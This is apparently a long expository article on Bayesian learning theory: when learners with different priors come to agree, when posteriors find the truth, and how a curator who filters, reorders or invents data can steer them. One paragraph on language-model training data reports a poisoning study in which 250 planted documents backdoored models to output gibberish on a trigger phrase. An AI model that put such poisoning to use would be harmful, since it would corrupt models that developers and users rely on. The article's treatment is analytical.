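# When Learned Beliefs Converge Regardless of Who Curates the Training Data

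## What a learner, a curator and convergence are

A Bayesian learner is a person or program that assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule as data come in. The resulting probabilities depend on the learner's starting opinions and on the data. Statisticians and philosophers have worried mostly about the starting opinions. Since the middle of the twentieth century, they have proved theorems on when enough data will bring learners with very different starting opinions to the same view.

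The curator is whoever decides which data a learner sees, in what order and how often, for example by running experiments, choosing books, crawling websites or discarding some of the material. A curator may be honest or hostile. The stream is the sequence of data the learner receives. The learner's beliefs converge if they approach a limit as the stream grows, but that limit may depend on the curator.

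### Bayes' rule and a coin of unknown bias

The bias of a coin is its probability of landing heads. Suppose a learner is sure that the bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, and has no idea which. Her prior, meaning her probabilities before she sees any flips, is one half on each. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data observed, so a single head has likelihood 0.4 if the bias is 0.4 and 0.6 if the bias is 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then rescales, so that the results sum to one:

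P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

After one head the products are 0.2 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. These new probabilities are her posterior. Her probability of heads on the next flip is the average of the two hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the posterior: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, up from 0.5 before the head.

With many flips, odds are easier to handle than probabilities. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, a form derived in QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Exchangeability and Bayesian Updating*. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Ten flips with seven heads therefore multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, about 5.1, and raise the learner's probability for the 0.6 hypothesis from 50% to 84%. A learner who began at 1% reaches 4.9% on the same flips. A learner who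 began at zero stays at zero whatever the coin does, and much of the theory depends on that case.

A less artificial learner allows any bias between 0 and 1. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which works roughly as if she had already seen α heads and β tails. After k heads in n flips, her posterior is Beta(α + k, β + n − k), and her probability of heads on the next flip is (α + k)/(α + β + n). Since α and β stay fixed while k and n grow, the prior matters less and less, and the posterior variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. QuantEcon's *Two Meanings of Probability* simulates a learner who starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5) when the true bias is 0.4. The middle 90% of her posterior ran from 0.34 to 0.50 after 100 flips, and from 0.38 to 0.43 after 1,000.

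All this assumes that the flips are independent and identically distributed given the bias, meaning that once the bias is known, each flip has the same probabilities and none carries information about another. A learner who already knows the bias should therefore not change her forecast even after a thousand heads in a row. When she does not know it, each flip gives her evidence about the bias, and so about later flips. To her the flips are exchangeable, which means that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. For the learner who thinks biases of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads each have probability 0.24. Two heads have probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give, because a first head is some evidence for a second.

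De Finetti proved in 1937 that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. If a learner treats the order of an endless run of coin flips as irrelevant, she is in effect reasoning as though the coin had an unknown bias and she had a prior over it. But exchangeability is the learner's assumption, and it can be a bad one if a curator picks each item based on the earlier ones.

### How to measure disagreement and error

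The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a single flip, two coins that land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.2 apart. Over three flips, they differ most on the event "more heads than tails", which has probability 0.352 for one and 0.648 for the other, so the distance is 0.296. Over an infinite sequence, the distance is 1, the maximum, because the event "60% of the flips are heads in the long run" has probability 1 for one coin and 0 for the other. Two forecasters can therefore be close on the next observation but very far apart on the whole future.

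A simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows how long such a gap can last. A sceptic with prior Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with prior Beta(8, 1) watch the same flips of a coin whose bias is 0.65. At the start they give heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 flips, 64.3% of them heads, their forecasts for the next flip differ by just over one percentage point. But the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. Each posterior now has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so a one-point gap is still large relative to its width. The distance does go to zero, but at a rate of about 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many flips.

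The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures something else: the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using one distribution when another is true. If the true bias is 0.6 and a forecaster uses 0.4, she loses on average

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

per flip. This is also the average amount by which each flip raises the logarithm of the odds on the true bias against the false one. After 100 flips the expected rise is 8.1, which corresponds to odds of about 3,300 to one for a learner who began at evens. Hence the usual reading of the quantity, found for instance in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022): the larger the divergence, the easier it is to reject the false hypothesis.

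KL divergence changes if the two distributions swap roles, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is 0.31 per flip when the forecast is 0.9 and the truth is 0.6, but 0.23 when the forecast is 0.6 and the truth is 0.9. It also has no upper bound. A forecaster who is certain of heads has an infinite loss at the first tail, even though her forecast for a single flip of a coin with bias 0.6 is only 0.4 away from the truth in total variation.

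### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a curator flips it out of the learners' sight. She reports every head but discards half of the tails at random. Out of 100 flips she reports, on average, 60 heads and 20 tails, so the stream is 75% heads. The sceptic and the optimist both receive this stream and take it at face value, so they come to agree on a wrong estimate of about 0.75. Another learner, whose curator reports every flip, settles at 0.6.

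The example gives different answers to three questions:

1. Do learners with different priors agree after the same stream? Here they do.
2. Does a single learner find the truth? The learner with the honest curator does, and the other two do not.
3. Do learners who get different streams from different curators end in the same place? Here they do not.

Learners merge when their beliefs come to agree after they see the same stream of data. A learner is consistent when its posterior concentrates on the distribution that truly produces the data. If two learners both approach the truth, they must also approach each other. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that, for exchangeable data, a weak form of merging is equivalent to consistency at every possible truth, a result that *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) extends. But particular learners can agree without being right. For example, two people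 who are both certain that a biased coin is fair will keep agreeing however it lands.

In a consistency theorem, "truth" means the process that produces the stream, and a curator who discards tails is part of that process. The sceptic and the optimist are right that 75% of what they will see is heads, but they mistake this for a fact about the coin. If they knew the curator's rule, they could work back from 0.75 to the coin's own probability of heads, 0.6. The classical theorems alone don't give them that rule.

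The question here is whether learned beliefs converge when different curators select the training data. The classical theorems cover two other cases. The merging theorems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, concern agents whose shared evidence accumulates without end. QuantEcon contrasts this with a line of work, begun by Aumann in 1976, in which the agents share a prior but have different private information. With two curators, the priors, the information and the rule for selecting that information may all differ.

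*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* contains the nearest thing to a reassuring baseline, a model of learning from private data. Two agents each see only their own signals. Both sets of signals depend on the same unknown quantity, and both agents know how. If each agent's signals are enough to identify the quantity, each learns it, so their beliefs converge on the truth without any shared data. Two honest curators who recorded flips of the same coin on different days would produce the same convergence. The agents converge only because each set of signals is a faithful sample and each agent knows how it is generated, and a curator can remove either condition.

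Philosophical arguments have relied heavily on the theorems on agreement. If learners with different priors converge rapidly on the same posterior, there is less reason to worry about the arbitrary element in the choice of a prior. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) lists this among the main reasons to study convergence. The underlying idea is that scientific objectivity lies in opinions converging as evidence accumulates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Peirce in 1877. But if the limit depends on the curator, the arbitrary element has only moved from the choice of a prior to the choice of a source.

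### What a curator can do

Curators differ in what they have the power to do to a stream, and the powers are not equally dangerous. A curator may be able to:

- choose which questions the data answer, for example which coin to flip, before any result is in;
- stop early, for example by flipping until heads are in the lead and then putting the coin away (with a fair coin that moment comes sooner or later with probability one);
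- filter after seeing the outcomes, as the curator who discards half the tails does;
- reorder the items, for example by putting all the heads first;
- duplicate or delete items: a learner who gets the ten flips above twice over, and takes the copies for new flips, arrives at odds of 26 to one where 5 to one would be right;
- insert false items, such as reports of flips that never took place.

Computer security covers the hostile cases on this list. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists "control over training set" among the capabilities. That heading is broad, since an attacker who can only add items is in a very different position from one who can also remove them. Honest curators routinely use several of the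 same powers, as when survey designers choose questions or people cleaning a dataset delete items.

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn from text that comes from many sources. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and cleaned the data with methods including deduplication and classification. The company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a repository of web pages, along with datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace. The developer is therefore one curator among several, and anyone who can edit a web page is potentially another. Such training does not explicitly apply Bayes' rule, so the theorems apply to these models only to the extent that their training resembles Bayesian updating, but the models clearly depend on their curators.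 Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that adversaries can easily manipulate the public web and might also infiltrate the outside contractors who supply data for later stages of training. In their experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared.

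## When learners who see the same data come to agree

Two learners who start with very different beliefs can end up with nearly the same ones after watching the same stream of data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this must happen under one condition. Their theorem concerns beliefs about an endless stream, but a much smaller case shows much of the idea.

### Two hypotheses and a ratio that never changes

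Suppose two learners consider the same two hypotheses, A and B, and agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes any given data. They differ only in their priors. The first gives A a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. Their odds on A are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the first learner's odds are 81 times the second's.

Bayes' rule multiplies both learners' odds by the same likelihood ratio. If the data favour A by a factor of L, then

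first learner's odds / second learner's odds = (9 × L) / (L / 9) = 81.

The ratio between the two learners' odds stays at 81 whatever the data are, but their probabilities can become almost identical. If the data favour A by a million to one, one learner's odds become 9 million to one and the other's about 111,000 to one, and their probabilities differ by about 0.000009. For the coin whose bias is either 0.4 or 0.6, evidence of that strength takes about 170 flips on average. If the data are equally likely under both hypotheses, L is 1, and the gap between their probabilities stays at 0.8 however much data they see.

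So the learners come to agree only because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, where odds of 100,000 to one and 9 million to one are nearly equal probabilities. They need decisive data to get there. A curator can keep them apart without lying by sending nothing informative. She can also drive them apart for a while with sound evidence. Suppose two learners give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, a gap of 0.09. Data that favour B by 30 to one lower these to 0.77 and 0.23, a gap of 0.54, which closes again only if more such evidence follows.

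In these examples both learners move in the same direction because they agree on what the data mean. Without that agreement they can move in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give an example in which one coin flip turns agreement into strong disagreement. Two learners both think a coin is fair and unrelated to some event G. The first gives G a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.9. Before the flip, both give a probability of one half to a "match", meaning that heads and G both happen or neither does. If the coin lands heads, a match requires G, so the first learner's probability of a match drops to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9. Both have followed Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagree about whether heads is evidence for or against a match.

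### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The 1962 theorem does not require the short list of hypotheses. It represents each learner as a probability distribution over entire infinite streams. For a learner with a prior over coin biases, this distribution is the average of the distributions for the individual coins, weighted by her prior.

The two learners have distributions P and Q. After n observations, each learner has a conditional distribution over all future observations, and dₙ is the total variation distance between these two conditional distributions. This distance takes into account every future event, including those that no finite amount of data can settle.

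The condition is that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. By the theorem, dₙ then goes to zero with Q-probability one. If the condition holds in both directions, each learner is certain in advance that their beliefs will merge.

QuantEcon gives a proof that follows the likelihood ratio between the learners,

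Zₙ = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations).

Each new observation multiplies this ratio by the observation's probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The expected value of this factor under P is 1, because weighting each possible observation's factor by its probability under P leaves its probability under Q, and those probabilities sum to 1. The ratio's expected next value under P is therefore its present value, which makes it a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.

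1. A martingale that never goes below zero settles down to a finite limit with probability one, by a theorem of Doob. Call the limit Z. Because of absolute continuity, Z captures the whole difference between the learners: to get Q's probability of any event, average Z over that event using P.
2. After n observations, the ratio still to come is Z/Zₙ. The total variation distance is half the average amount by which this ratio departs from 1, so dₙ = E[|Z − Zₙ|] / (2Zₙ), where the average is P's, given the first n observations.
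3. The denominator does not shrink to nothing. The event "Z is zero" has Q-probability zero, since averaging Z over it gives zero.
4. The numerator goes to zero. Zₙ approaches Z, but the average runs over all the futures that are still open, and a few of them with an enormous Z could keep it up. The proof therefore cuts Z off at some large number M. The capped part is bounded, so its average error vanishes. The part above M adds, in the limit, at most twice the amount by which Z exceeds M on the actual stream, and that amount is zero once M is large enough.

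Informally, once the ratio has settled, each new observation multiplies it by a factor very close to 1, so the two learners must give that observation nearly the same probability.

The ratio need not settle at 1, just as the ratio of 81 never moved. Take the earlier sceptic and optimist, with priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1). If the share of heads tends to 0.65, the ratio of the probability the sceptic gave this stream at the outset to the probability the optimist gave it tends to (0.35/0.65)⁷, or about 1/76. That gap remains, but it stops affecting what the sceptic expects next.

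### What happens with one particular coin

The sceptic and the optimist satisfy the condition in both directions, since each prior covers every bias between 0 and 1. Yet in QuantEcon's simulation, their forecasts of the entire future were still 0.23 apart after 600 flips of a coin of bias 0.65. An infinite run of flips reveals the bias, so the distance between these forecasts equals the distance between the two posteriors over the bias. After n flips, the posterior means are 7/(n + 9) apart, and each posterior has a standard deviation of about √(0.65 × 0.35/n). The gap between the means shrinks faster than the posteriors narrow, but only by a factor of √n, so the distance between the posteriors is about 5.85/√n. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

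How quickly the learners come to agree also depends on the coin. QuantEcon generated 80 more streams, each from a coin whose bias was drawn from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 flips the average distance was still 0.30. The five slowest coins all had biases below 0.004. The optimist gives such coins so little prior probability that she needs a great many tails before she agrees with the sceptic.

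The Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees merging with probability one under the learners' own distributions, but this guarantee doesn't cover the coin of bias 0.65. Both learners have smooth priors, which give probability zero to any exact value of the bias. Both therefore give probability zero to the set of streams in which the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65, and the theorem doesn't determine whether merging occurs on those streams.

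If the flips come from a fixed coin, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that both learners' posteriors approach the same bell curve, and therefore each other. The curve is centred on the observed share of heads and has variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the coin's true bias and n is the number of flips.

Even so, the learners' distributions over the whole future merge with each other but not with the true one. Someone who knew the coin's bias would be certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.65, but the sceptic and the optimist both give that event probability zero after any finite number of flips. Their distance from the true distribution therefore stays at 1, although their posteriors are consistent, meaning that they concentrate around 0.65.

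### When absolute continuity fails

Merging fails most clearly when both learners are certain of different things. If one is sure the coin's bias is 0.30 and the other is sure it is 0.75, no flip changes either learner's belief. Their forecasts for the next flip stay 0.45 apart, and their forecasts for the whole future stay at distance 1.

The condition can also hold in only one direction. QuantEcon pairs a narrow learner, whose prior is spread evenly over biases below one half, with a broad learner, whose prior is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The broad learner considers every bias that the narrow one does, as well as those above one half. The distance between them equals the broad learner's current probability that the bias is above one half. This distance goes to 0 if the coin's bias is below one half and to 1 if it is above. The narrow learner is therefore certain that they will merge, while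 the broad learner thinks the chance is fifty-fifty.

Nielsen and Stewart proved that this pattern is general, and they call the result the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any distribution P splits into two parts relative to another distribution Q. One part, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The other, with weight 1 − δ, sits entirely on an event to which Q gives probability zero. If Q gives positive probability to every finite run of data that P does, then P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarising, which means that the distance goes to 1. P gives probability zero to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or fluctuating for ever. For the broad learner above, δ is one half. The proof treats P as a mixture of its two parts. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to the first part. The second gives probability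 one to an event to which Q gives probability zero, and updating cannot change a probability of zero.

A learner who is certain of merging must therefore satisfy absolute continuity. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had already shown this in 1994 under somewhat narrower assumptions.

Even a very small breach of this condition can matter if a curator knows how to exploit it. Suppose two learners share the same uniform prior over coin biases, except that the first gives a 1% probability to heads and tails alternating forever, starting with heads. Their beliefs start 0.01 apart. If the curator makes the flips alternate in that order, the distance rises to 0.99997 after 20 flips. The first learner is then almost certain of the pattern, while the second sees an ordinary coin that looks fair. The first learner gave this outcome only a 1% chance, but the learner's probabilities don't limit which flips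 the curator can choose.

Nielsen and Stewart make a related complaint about the phrase "almost surely", which in mathematics means "with probability one". They quote the philosopher John Earman, who called it "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". The probability is the learner's own. That is a reasonable standard for judging whether a learner's beliefs are consistent with one another, but it offers little protection against someone who picks the data.

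### Agreeing on the near future only

Agreement on the whole infinite future is a strong requirement. Kalai and Lehrer defined a weaker one, called weak merging, in which two learners' forecasts converge for any fixed number of future observations, such as the next one or the next hundred.

QuantEcon shows the difference between weak and full merging with a stream of noisy measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. One learner expects every measurement to average zero, while the other expects the m-th measurement to average 2/√m. Their forecasts for the next measurement converge, so they merge weakly. But the differences shrink too slowly for full merging, and the distance between their forecasts of the entire infinite future stays at 1. If the second learner instead expects an average of 2/m, the differences shrink fast enough for full merging, and the distance falls to 0.08 after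 100 measurements. By a 1948 theorem of Kakutani, if two learners treat the observations as independent and neither ever rules out an outcome that the other allows, then either their beliefs are absolutely continuous in both directions or each is certain of something that the other thinks impossible.

Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relax the demand further by requiring agreement only about the near future and allowing exceptional times, as long as these become vanishingly rare. They found a necessary and sufficient condition for this, which many cases without absolute continuity satisfy. For example, it is enough for one learner's beliefs to be spread out around the other's. This fits the learner with a smooth prior over coin biases, who never matches the true coin on the whole future but predicts the next flip better and better. Such agreement may be enough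 for a learner who has to act on the next few observations.

### How much agreement the theorem assumes

The economists Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico have been the most persistent critics of absolute continuity. They argue that the condition already contains most of the agreement the theorem appears to produce.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, give another proof of the theorem, using bets. Suppose one learner is sure that a coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and another is sure that the probability is 0.6. The first pays the second $9 for every head, and the second pays the first $11 for every tail. The first expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9, or $1 a flip. The second expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11, which is also $1 a flip. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of averaging a gain of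 $1 a flip in the long run, and each thinks it impossible that the other will. The general proof constructs similar bets whenever two learners keep disagreeing by some minimum amount. Lasting disagreement about probabilities therefore implies disagreement about which events are possible, which absolute continuity rules out.

On this view, assuming absolute continuity nearly amounts to assuming convergence. The assumption sounds mild because in a finite setting it only rules out dogmatism, but it demands more when the data stream is infinite. A learner who thinks all sequences of coin flips of a given length are equally likely is in effect certain that the coin is fair, so she can learn nothing from the flips, even though she seems completely open-minded.

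Kalai and Lehrer defended the condition with a "grain of truth" argument. If one learner's prior gives even a small positive weight to the other's entire distribution, she cannot rule out anything the other thinks possible, so the condition holds. Miller and Sanchirico reply that there are uncountably many distributions, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many of them. To include the right one, a learner must know a great deal before the first observation.

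A year later, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) went further in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, asking what happens if two priors over streams of zeros and ones are drawn at random. They picture a prior as a tree with a separate forecast at every possible history, and any set of forecasts in the tree is a coherent prior. For example, a fair coin might decide at each history whether a learner's forecast is 1/3 or 2/3. Two learners with priors drawn this way will differ by 1/3 at about half of the histories they pass through, however long they watch. The theorem covers a wide range of ways to draw priors, and under all of them the two learners have no chance of merging, even weakly.

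The result is correct, but a learner built like this cannot learn from experience, because her forecast after a thousand observations has no connection with what she observed. People and programs that learn anything have more structure. The theorem does not cover the learners with beta priors, since their forecasts are all close to the observed share of heads after enough flips. They come to agree because they all assume from the start that the order of the flips carries no information. Miller and Sanchirico conclude that theorists should state such restrictions openly and base them on evidence of how people actually form beliefs, which seems right.

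Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, identifies one such shared assumption for learners whose priors a computer could calculate. A stream is algorithmically random for a learner if it passes every computable statistical test that the learner expects a typical stream to pass. For a learner who is sure that a coin is fair, a random stream must have heads half the time in the long run, among many other regularities. Zaffora Blando proves that if every stream that is random for one learner is also random for the other, the second will merge with the first. This holds for most of the standard definitions of randomness. The learners therefore have to agree on the large-scale regularities that they expect in the data. Agreement about randomness is a stronger requirement than absolute continuity, so the theorem doesn't make merging any easier to achieve.

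A less obvious assumption is that the learners know exactly what they have observed. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) studies learners whose shared evidence only shifts their probabilities, such as a glimpse of a coin in bad light. The theorem extends to uncertain evidence that Huttegger calls "solid", but merging does not generally follow when the evidence is "fluid".

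The other assumption is countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference do not require it. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that merging can fail without it, even when the learners' initial opinions are compatible. Two opinions may then agree on the probability of every finite history and differ only about infinite ones. If a learner mixes the two, her opinion rules out nothing that either allows, but she can never learn from data which to drop.

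They also link merging to the problem of detecting a bluffer, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. If forecasters may announce any opinion that fits Savage's axioms, a bluffer can pass any test that honest experts are likely to pass by drawing an announcement at random from a suitable distribution. If forecasters may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion, there is a test that honest experts are likely to pass but no bluffer can be sure of passing.

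### Agreement without any law for the data

All the merging theorems above hold with probability one under somebody's distribution, but a hostile curator doesn't have to draw her stream from any distribution. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) assumes no distribution for the data. Before each observation, two forecasters announce probabilities for the entire future. A bettor starts with one unit of money against each forecaster and bets at the odds they announce. The next observation can then be anything.

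Vovk proved that the bettor has a strategy that guarantees at least one of three outcomes: the two forecasts converge in total variation, her capital against the first forecaster grows without limit, or her capital against the second does. Unlimited winnings discredit a forecaster because, if the forecaster's probabilities were right, the chance of a bettor ever multiplying her money by 1,000 by betting against them would be at most one in a thousand.

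To see how the strategy works, suppose one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other always gives it 0.6. Against the first, the bettor makes a bet that raises her capital by a quarter after heads and lowers it by a sixth after tails. Against the second, she does the reverse. Each bet is fair by that forecaster's probabilities. But whichever way the coin lands, one capital is multiplied by 5/4 and the other by 5/6, so their product grows by a factor of 25/24 on every flip. After 200 flips the product has grown by a factor of about 3,500, so at least one of the two capitals has grown by a factor of at least 59. This holds no matter who chose the flips or why. In general, whenever the forecasts are more than a set amount apart, the bettor can find bets over some number of coming observations that raise the product by at least a fixed factor. If the forecasts never converge,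 she can keep doing this forever.

Vovk's main reservation is that the theorem is purely asymptotic. It gives no number of observations by which the forecasters must either agree or lose money. More precise versions exist, but only for forecasts one step ahead.

### What remains open to a hostile curator

After n flips, the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts for the next flip differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), whatever the flips are. A curator who chooses which flips they see therefore can't stop these forecasts from converging as n grows.

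These two learners can fail to agree on the whole future, even though they satisfy absolute continuity in both directions. Suppose the curator sends only heads. After n heads, the sceptic gives tails a probability of 8/(n + 9) and the optimist gives it 1/(n + 9). Both probabilities shrink, but the sceptic's is always eight times the optimist's, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future levels off at about 0.94. This doesn't contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because both learners gave an endless run of heads probability zero. Vovk's theorem does apply, and here the bettor wins against both learners. By betting on heads at each learner's odds for the first 1,000 flips, she multiplies her money by 126 against the optimist and by about 10¹⁹ against the sceptic.

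Receiving the same stream gives two learners a protection against a hostile curator, even if she filters, reorders, duplicates or invents data as she likes. Either they come to agree about the stream's future, or at least one of them turns out to be a demonstrably bad forecaster of it.

These results concern only the reports the learners see, not the world behind them. When a curator discards half the tails of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the sceptic and the optimist both come to predict 75% heads. A third learner knows the coin's true bias and expects the reports to match it. She is the only one of the three with a true belief about the coin, but she ends up discredited because her forecasts of the reports are wrong. A bettor who uses the 75% forecast against her can expect to multiply his money roughly 150-fold in 100 reports.

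These theorems also do not guarantee agreement between learners who receive different streams, even if they start with the same beliefs. Suppose two learners share a uniform prior, and one receives 600 reports from an honest curator while the other receives 600 from the curator who discards tails. The first learner's posterior is then centred near 0.60 and the second's near 0.75, each with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The distance between the posteriors is almost 1, and more data from the same two curators brings it closer to 1.

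## When a learner's beliefs settle on the truth

Two learners who receive different data streams can still end in agreement if each finds the truth on her own. In 1949, Joseph Doob published the first general theorem on when this happens. He assumed that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that different hypotheses predict different data, a condition called identifiability. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives an example where identifiability fails, because flips can reveal whether a coin favours heads or tails but not whether it is a nickel or a dime. Under Doob's assumptions and some mild technical ones, a learner's posterior concentrates on the true distribution, except for a set of possible truths to which her prior gives probability zero.

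The proof again uses a martingale, here the learner's probability for any set of hypotheses. This probability converges to what she would believe after seeing an endless stream of independent draws. She could identify the true hypothesis from the long-run frequencies in that stream, so the limit is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it does not. But this convergence holds with probability one under the learner's own beliefs, as though someone had drawn the truth at random from her prior.

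The exceptional set can therefore be very large. If a learner is certain that a coin's bias is 0.3, the set contains every other bias. The theorem also does not identify the set's members, a drawback that Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025) point out in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*. Like the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, it gives a learner with a uniform prior no guarantee that she will learn a coin's bias if that bias is exactly 0.65.

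A learner finds a coin's bias if and only if her prior gives positive probability to every interval around it. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) explains that the same holds for dice and for any other process with finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, a prior can meet this requirement and still lead the learner to a false belief.

### Schwartz's theorem

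In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found conditions that guarantee success at one particular truth. Call the true distribution P₀, and let U be any region of hypotheses around it. The posterior probability of U goes to 1, with probability one under P₀ itself, if two conditions hold:

- **Tests.** Some rule accepts or rejects P₀ after n observations, and its errors vanish as n grows. The probability of rejecting P₀ when it is true goes to zero. So does the highest probability, over all the rivals outside U, of accepting P₀ when that rival is true.
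- **Prior mass near the truth.** For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose KL divergence from P₀ is below ε. Statisticians then say that P₀ lies in the KL support of the prior.

*Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026), a machine-learning paper, still uses the theorem in this form.

Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.6 and the rival hypotheses differ from that by at least 0.1. A suitable test is to accept 0.6 if the share of heads is within 0.05 of it. A standard bound shows that each kind of error has a probability of at most 2e^(−0.005n) after n flips, which is about one in 11,000 after 2,000 flips.

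The posterior probability of the rivals is their total likelihood, weighted by the prior, divided by the total weighted likelihood of all hypotheses. The proof divides the numerator and denominator by the likelihood of P₀ and compares how fast each falls.

1. The denominator does not fall exponentially. A hypothesis with KL divergence below ε loses less than ε of log-likelihood per observation in the long run, so its likelihood relative to P₀ eventually stays above e^(−εn). Such hypotheses have some fixed prior probability between them, and ε can be as small as we like.
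2. The numerator does fall exponentially. Any single rival loses likelihood at that rate, but among infinitely many rivals a few might fit the data by luck, and the tests limit how much these can matter. By splitting the data into blocks and combining the verdicts, one can make the errors of the tests exponentially small. On streams that pass the test, the numerator's expected value under P₀ is then at most the rivals' average probability of passing, which is below e^(−bn) for some b > 0.
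3. With ε smaller than b, the fraction goes to zero.

Suppose a learner with a uniform prior sees 600 heads in 1,000 flips of a coin with bias 0.6. Relative to the likelihood of the true bias, the denominator in Bayes' rule falls only to about 0.04, while the likelihood of a fair coin falls by a factor of about 560 million.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) gives an example in which the data fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. Each position allows some data that any other rules out, so the KL divergence between any two positions is infinite and no prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition. The posterior still converges to the true position. A prior can also be too narrow for Bayes' rule to work at all. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2017) describes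 a statistician who is certain that her errors are never negative. Sooner or later she sees an observation that is impossible under every hypothesis her prior allows, and the formula for her posterior becomes zero divided by zero.

The tests do not use Bayes' rule. *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures* (2008) notes that proofs of consistency usually rest on assumptions under which non-Bayesian methods would also find the truth.

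### A learner who becomes certain of the wrong coin

The following case simplifies constructions by David Freedman that Kleijn explains. A curator flips a fair coin until the first head, reports how many flips it took, and starts again. The report is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so there are infinitely many possible reports. The learner considers these hypotheses:

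- Q: the curator is honest, but the coin lands heads with probability 3/4.
- H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on: under Hₘ the coin is fair, but the curator discards every result above m.

The truth, a fair coin with an honest curator, is not on the list, but the total variation distance between it and Hₘ for a single report is 1/2ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. The learner gives Q a probability of one half. She divides the other half among the Hₘ in proportion to 10^(−4ᵐ), so H₁ gets nearly all of it, H₂ gets 5 × 10⁻¹³ and H₃ gets 5 × 10⁻⁶¹. Her prior therefore gives positive probability to every total variation neighbourhood of the truth.

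A single report above m permanently refutes Hₘ, and such a report arrives after 2ᵐ reports on average. No report refutes Q, though its likelihood relative to the truth falls by an average factor of 4/3 per report. For m of 2 or more, the prior probability of Hₘ is so far below Q's that Hₘ would need more than 4ᵐ typical reports to become more probable than Q. The chance that Hₘ goes unrefuted for that long is below e^(−2ᵐ). The sum of these chances over all m is finite, so with probability one only finitely many of the Hₘ go unrefuted for that long, and later reports refute those too. The learner's probability for Q therefore goes to 1.

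Suppose the largest of the first 100 reports is 7, which refutes H₁ to H₆. H₇ fits the data about twice as well as the truth does, while Q fits them about 3 × 10¹² times worse than the truth. But the prior probability of H₇ was about 10^(−16,380), so the odds on Q are still more than 10^(16,000) to one. The learner therefore calculates correctly when she expects three-quarters of future reports to be 1, although only about half of the reports so far have been.

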